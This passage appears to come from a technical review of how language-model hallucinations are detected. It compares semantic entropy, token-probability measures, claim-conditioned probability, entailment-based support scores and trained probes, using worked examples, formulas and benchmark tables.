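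*BEACON* also used a weak grading method, counting an answer as right if the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of a reference answer exceeded 0.85. Hoche and colleagues found that contradictory answers can have very similar embeddings, so a wrong date could pass while a correct answer in a full sentence failed. Semantic entropy's lead of about 0.05 over token uncertainty is therefore only slight evidence in its favour.

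### Answer format, model and task

Results can also differ for reasons that have nothing to do with mistakes in testing. One is the form of the answers. Janiak and colleagues tested the same models with and without examples in the prompt, and the judge model graded both sets:

| Model and prompt | Semantic entropy | Length-normalised sequence entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, no examples | 0.760 | 0.617 |
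| Llama, five examples | 0.773 | 0.759 |
| Mistral, no examples | 0.712 | 0.633 |
| Mistral, five examples | 0.732 | 0.659 |

For Llama, the examples removed nearly all of semantic entropy's advantage, as the argument from paraphrase predicts. Once a model has learned from the examples to answer "1813" instead of writing a sentence, it produces few paraphrases to group. For Mistral, the gap hardly changed, perhaps because its answers stayed more varied in form. The researchers report that models often ignored the instruction to be brief.

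Detection also depends on the kind of question. In *OpenHalDet*, semantic entropy averaged 0.73 on TriviaQA and 0.57 on TruthfulQA over the four main models. The lower score on TruthfulQA would be expected if models repeat popular misconceptions in every sample. But *BEACON*'s classifier did best on TruthfulQA, so the dataset is not equally hard for every detector or model.

Training probably contributes to the difference between models. Aichberger and colleagues reported an AUROC of about 0.85 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA with OPT models, which were not trained as assistants. All the models in *OpenHalDet* had this training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that this training often makes models overconfident, and if it also makes wrong answers more consistent, semantic entropy will detect fewer of them. The two studies also graded answers differently and used different formulas, so comparing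 them does not isolate the effect of training. A clearer test would compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model, with everything else the same.

### Wrong answers and confabulations

All these tests measure how well a detector finds wrong answers, whereas Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to find confabulations. The difference can change which detector comes out ahead. AUROC is an average over wrong answers, so it splits exactly into two parts:

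$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \pi A_{\text{arbitrary}} + (1-\pi) A_{\text{repeated}}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of wrong answers that are arbitrary, and $A_{\text{arbitrary}}$ is the chance that one of them scores higher than a randomly chosen right answer. $A_{\text{repeated}}$ is the same chance for errors that recur in every sample.

Suppose semantic entropy has an $A_{\text{arbitrary}}$ of 0.90. Every repeated error has an entropy of zero, and so do 70% of the right answers. Since ties count as half, $A_{\text{repeated}}$ is 0.35. Suppose also that a token-based score is equally good at finding both kinds of error, with an AUROC of 0.75 on each. The result then depends on the mix of errors:

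| Share of errors that are arbitrary | Semantic entropy | Token-based score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Semantic entropy does better than the other detector on the first mix and clearly worse on the second, although neither detector has changed. Semantic entropy detects confabulations equally well in both mixes.

The share of repeated errors does seem to vary this much in practice. Samples all agreed for a far smaller share of wrong answers in the test by Li, Dai and Li than in the tests by Pawar and colleagues, though loose clustering probably explains part of the gap. A change in the share of repeated errors could explain part of the difference between the strong results of 2024 and the weak ones of 2026.

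The claim that semantic entropy detects confabulations is about $A_{\text{arbitrary}}$. None of these studies recorded which errors were arbitrary, so none measured $A_{\text{arbitrary}}$.

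## Applying the measures to long answers

A long answer makes many claims, some of which may be true and others false. Comparing whole texts fails here because two accurate biographies of one person may cover different facts. If one describes her education and the other her prizes, the clustering step counts them as having different meanings, so ten accurate biographies can get the highest possible uncertainty score.

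Resampling one sentence at a time doesn't solve the problem. Farquhar and colleagues found that the new sentence often changes the subject, describing the person's family one time and their profession the next. They compare this to paraphrase, since the model is uncertain about the order of the facts rather than the facts themselves.

The chain rule can separate the two. Let $T$ be the topic of the next claim, such as birthplace or profession. If each meaning $C$ belongs to only one topic, then

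$$H(S \mid x) = \underbrace{H(T \mid x)}_{\text{choice of topic}} + \underbrace{H(C \mid T, x)}_{\text{uncertainty about the fact}} + \underbrace{H(S \mid C, x)}_{\text{wording entropy}}.$$

Semantic entropy removes the last term but keeps the first. If a model is equally likely to mention a birthplace or a profession next, and always gives the same birthplace and the same profession, the semantic entropy of its next sentence is 0.69. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the same three kinds of uncertainty and argues that only uncertainty about the fact matters for checking facts.

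### Turning claims into questions

Farquhar and colleagues fix the topic by asking a question about it. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A language model splits the paragraph into factual claims and writes each as a separate sentence.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer. The prompt asks for three questions and runs twice. It discourages yes-or-no questions and forbids using the claim's specific facts in a question.
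3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. Its prompt includes the user's request and the text that came before the claim.
4. The program computes discrete semantic entropy for each question over the three new answers and the original claim, using the looser entailment rule.
5. It averages the entropies of the six questions.

The fourth step has to include the original claim. If all three new answers agree with each other but contradict the claim, the entropy is 0.56 with the claim and 0 without it.

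Suppose a biography of an invented botanist states that she joined the University of Leeds in 1962. The model reliably names the university but guesses the year:

| Question | New answers | Cluster sizes | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which university did she join? | Leeds, Leeds, Leeds | 4 | 0 |
| Where was her academic post? | Leeds, Leeds, Leeds | 4 | 0 |
| In which city did she work? | Leeds, Leeds, Leeds | 4 | 0 |
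| What did she do after her doctorate? | Joined Leeds, joined Leeds, travelled to Kenya | 3, 1 | 0.56 |
| When did she take up her post? | 1958, 1962, 1965 | 2, 1, 1 | 1.04 |
| In what year did her academic career begin? | 1957, 1960, 1964 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.39 |

The claim's score is the average, 0.50. The three questions about the university dilute the doubt about the year, much as filler tokens dilute a doubtful fact under length normalisation. A claim with one odd answer to each question would score 0.56 and rank as more uncertain. Using the highest entropy instead of the average would avoid this, but then one badly written question could cause a true claim to be flagged.

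### The FactualBio test

To test the procedure, Farquhar and colleagues built a dataset called FactualBio. They chose 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little detailed coverage elsewhere, and had GPT-4 write a paragraph about each. The paragraphs contained 150 claims, and the researchers judged 45 of them false.

Two other methods served as baselines for semantic entropy. The first was to ask GPT-4 directly whether a claim is likely to be true. The second was a version of *P*(True) in which GPT-4 also sees its new answers and is asked ten times whether the original answer is true. The score is the share of "yes" replies. Semantic entropy had a substantially higher AUROC and AURAC than either baseline. It also gave the highest accuracy when up to 20% of the claims were rejected, but *P*(True) was slightly more accurate when more were rejected.

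The test included only 45 false claims and 105 true ones, so an AUROC of about 0.75 would have a standard error of about 0.05 even if the claims were independent, and claims from the same biography probably aren't. The researchers also lacked GPT-4's token probabilities, so they could not compare semantic entropy with any measure based on them.

Farquhar and colleagues call question writing the main source of error in the procedure. Because the questions were sometimes poorly targeted or missed an obvious part of the claim, the team ran the prompt twice. The procedure also takes a lot of computation because each claim needs 18 new answers. An average FactualBio paragraph, with about seven claims in 442 characters, needs about 130 answers. *SeSE* (2025), which uses the procedure as a baseline, notes the procedure's added assumptions and complexity.

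### Comparing claims with other full answers

A simpler method is to sample several more full answers and check whether each one supports the claim. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared this with asking questions. They tested five models from Google, OpenAI and Meta on 500 requests for biographies and 400 for facts about science and geography. A language model graded each claim against the relevant Wikipedia article. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the five models, using the best version of each method:

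| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each claim with ten other full answers | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Ask a question about each claim | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Asking questions did worse for every model. Bouchard and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of the claims. For example, one claim was that Katherine Ryan was an actor. She is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, while asking whether she was an actor gives the answer away. A sentence listing all five professions would allow a better question, because only the full list would answer it completely. Splitting the claim about the botanist into a university and a year would stop one from diluting the other, but splitting claims too finely makes it harder to write a question with one right answer.

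The result is weaker evidence against the procedure of Farquhar and colleagues, who used larger claims and asked six questions about each. Bouchard and colleagues asked one question per claim. They also compared the new answers only with one another, so a model that consistently contradicted its own earlier claim would still have appeared confident.

Their best way of comparing a claim with full answers was to average the probability that each answer entails it:

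$$\text{confidence}(c) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} P(y_j \text{ entails } c).$$

An answer $y_j$ that doesn't mention the claim lowers this confidence. An alternative score, the average probability that an answer does not contradict the claim, largely ignores such omissions. It did worse in all ten combinations of model and dataset. One explanation is that models repeat true facts more often than false ones. Which topics an answer covers would then help to predict errors, and a detector should not discard all of that information. The entailment model may also be better at recognising support than contradiction in a long text.

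Bouchard and colleagues also scored whole biographies, and measured how well each score correlated with the share of claims that were correct. For four of the models they could include a measure based on token probabilities:

| Score | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of whole answers | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Semantic entropy from questions about each claim | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
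| Support for each claim in other full answers | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Length-normalised probability of the answer | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

For biographies, this evidence favours measuring meanings over the probability of the whole token sequence, provided the program scores one claim at a time. But the best score is not an entropy, and on the two GPT models, semantic entropy from questions only matched sequence probability. On science and geography, the correlations were generally weaker and the methods ranked in a different order.

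### Token probabilities within a claim

Token probabilities have an advantage on long answers, because a program can score a claim using only the tokens that express it. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) recommends this approach, and argues that sampling cannot work for individual claims because other samples may not mention them. The results of Bouchard and colleagues contradict that argument against sampling.

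Choosing a topic affects token probabilities too. Suppose a model has written "She graduated in" and gives the next word these probabilities:

| Next word | Probability | Compared with "law" |
|---|---|---|
| law | 0.3 | Same claim |
| jurisprudence | 0.1 | Same claim in other words |
| history | 0.1 | Contradicts it |
| 1962 | 0.5 | Different topic |

The word "law" has a probability of only 0.3, mainly because the model could have given a year instead. Fadeeva and colleagues correct for this with *claim-conditioned probability* (CCP). An entailment model compares each alternative with the word the model wrote. CCP then divides the probability of the words that keep the meaning by the probability of all the words on the same topic:

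$$\text{CCP} = \frac{P(\text{same meaning})}{P(\text{same meaning}) + P(\text{contradiction})} = \frac{0.3 + 0.1}{0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1} = 0.8.$$

The uncertainty of a claim is one minus the product of its words' CCP values. This measure combines token probabilities with a comparison of meanings, without generating more full answers. On biographies from seven models in four languages, it detected false claims better than the claim's token probability, its maximum token entropy or *P*(True). *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) replaces the entailment model with statistics about neighbouring tokens. Across 16 models, it performed about as well on average as the best existing methods and was much faster.

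CCP did less well in a test by Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* They divided 157 biographies written by ChatGPT into 18,785 short units, which they call entities, and labelled 15% of them as hallucinated. Using token probabilities from Llama 3 8B, they got these results:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.57 |
| Token entropy | 0.57 |
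| CCP | 0.57 |
| SAR | 0.67 |
| Focus | 0.78 |

*Focus* scores only keywords, adjusts for how common each word is, and adds part of the uncertainty of the earlier tokens that the model attended to. At the threshold that best balanced errors caught against false alarms, token probability caught 74% of the hallucinated entities, but only 18% of the entities it flagged were hallucinated, compared with the 15% expected from flagging entities at random.

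The text came from ChatGPT and the probabilities from a different model, which may not have been uncertain about the same facts. Fadeeva and colleagues had warned against this kind of substitution. The dataset also counts words such as "he" and "on" as correct entities, so some of the advantage of SAR and Focus may come from giving these words less weight.

*IUQ* (2026) also reports that token probabilities become less useful as answers get longer. It therefore asks questions about each claim and applies token probabilities to the short answers. This keeps the token measure but again requires good questions.

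### Probes for false entities

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes that score each token as the model writes it, to detect false names, dates, citations and similar details. These probes are trained on labels of what is false, whereas semantic entropy probes are trained to predict how much a model's answers vary.

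To make the labels, the researchers collected long answers to requests for detailed facts. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities and searched the web for evidence for each. An entity counted as hallucinated if Claude found it to be wrong or could not verify it. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. In a separate test with inserted errors, the process caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

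The simplest probe is a logistic regression, like a semantic entropy probe, but it reads the hidden state at every token, from a layer near the end of the model. An entity's score is the highest probability the probe gives any of its tokens. Sometimes only part of an entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may be only in the last two digits, so the training loss shifts gradually from scoring every token to scoring only the highest-scoring token in each entity. A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model's earlier layers. This can change what the model writes, although a penalty for departing from the original model kept the changes small.

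The researchers tested the probes on two Llama models, using LongFact, a set of requests for detailed facts, and HealthBench, a set of medical questions that they had left out of the training data. These are the AUROCs:

| Method | LongFact, 8B | LongFact, 70B | HealthBench, 8B | HealthBench, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Token entropy | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
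| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Simple probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| LoRA probe | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The token measures did as well as semantic entropy or slightly better. However, at a threshold that flagged 10% of the correct entities on LongFact, semantic entropy caught 39% of the 70B model's hallucinated entities and perplexity caught 30%. These results do not clearly favour either uncertainty about meanings or uncertainty about token sequences.

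Obeso and colleagues took the text up to each entity, sampled ten short continuations and clustered them by meaning. This differs from the procedure of Farquhar and colleagues, so the results do not test that procedure. Starting just before the entity leaves the model less room to change the subject, but it can still continue "She was born in" with either a year or a town.

The probes' lead over both kinds of uncertainty is much larger, but part of it may come from the labels. Claude marked entities it could not verify as hallucinated, so a probe could score well by learning which kinds of detail are hard to find online. The other methods could not learn this. When the labels came from known answers, the simple probe for the 8B model led semantic entropy by less than 0.01 on TriviaQA and trailed it by about the same amount on mathematics problems. For the 70B model, the probe still led by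 0.14 on TriviaQA and 0.07 on mathematics problems.

The good results on medical questions also weaken the objection that trained detectors fail on unfamiliar subjects. The format of the training data mattered more than its subject. When tested on long answers, probes trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers.

Like semantic entropy probes, these probes add almost no computation once trained, whereas semantic entropy would need 400 continuations for an answer with 40 entities. Labelling the training data is expensive, but probes trained on one model's answers usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC when used to check another model's answers.

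The best probes caught only about 70% of the hallucinated entities while wrongly flagging 10% of the correct ones. Probes can also miss false relationships between real people or institutions, because no single entity is invented. Asking the models directly whether a sentence contained a hallucination worked less well, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers.

### Errors that build on earlier errors

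A model writes each new token after reading everything it has already written, including its mistakes. If a biography wrongly calls someone a chemist, the model may go on to invent a chemistry prize. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how often one false claim follows another in long answers from the Qwen3 models, using Claude with web search to check the claims. The comparison included only answers that contained both true and false claims:

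| Model | Next claim false after a true one | Next claim false after a false one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The larger model makes fewer errors after both true and false claims, but its ratio is higher because errors after true claims fell by a larger proportion. Some of the pattern may arise because neighbouring claims concern the same obscure subject, so the ratio alone does not prove that the first error causes the second.

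Chakrabarti predicts that detectors based only on a model's own distribution will miss many of these later errors. The argument compares the model's probability for each possible token, $p_M$, with that of a stronger model, $p_O$. If $\delta = \ln p_M - \ln p_O$, then averaging over tokens drawn from $p_M$ gives

$$\mathrm{E}[\delta^2] = \mathrm{KL}(p_M \,\|\, p_O)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta].$$

Chakrabarti calls the variance "risk". Suppose the first model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The variance is 0 if the stronger model gives them the same probabilities, and 0.52 if it gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The first model's entropy is 0.33 in both cases, and any other score calculated from its distribution alone is also the same in both. Such a score could still correlate with the variance across many tokens, so experiments are needed to find out whether detectors miss these errors.

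Token entropy behaved as Chakrabarti predicted. For Qwen3 8B, it averaged 0.57 nats just before the first false claim, rose to 1.39 where the claim began, and then lost half the increase in less than one token. The variance took several tokens to fall by half. A token measure may therefore flag the first error but give low scores to later claims that follow from it.

To test semantic entropy, Chakrabarti used 25 sampled answers to each prompt. An entailment model classified each answer as supporting a claim, contradicting it or doing neither, which gave at most three clusters. For the four models tested, average semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. These later errors made up most of the false claims, with 10,900 of them compared with 2,858 first errors.

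However, low entropy in this test does not necessarily mean that the samples agree with the claim. If one of the 25 answers mentions an invented prize and the other 24 don't, the entropy is only 0.17, close to the average for later errors from the 8B model. A score based on the share of answers that support the claim would give the prize 4% confidence and flag it. The low scores may therefore come partly from using entropy where a measure of support would have worked better. The test also compared false claims only with other false claims. If semantic entropy falls just as much on later true claims, the detector's ranking could be unaffected. Chakrabarti does not claim to have compared detection methods directly.

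Farquhar and colleagues' procedure may be more vulnerable to these errors because the model sees the earlier text when it answers each question. If that text wrongly calls the person a chemist, all three new answers may name a chemistry prize. Full answers sampled from the original prompt don't contain that mistake unless the model makes it again. Leaving the earlier text out of the questions would give the same protection, but the question writer would have to state who and what each claim is about.
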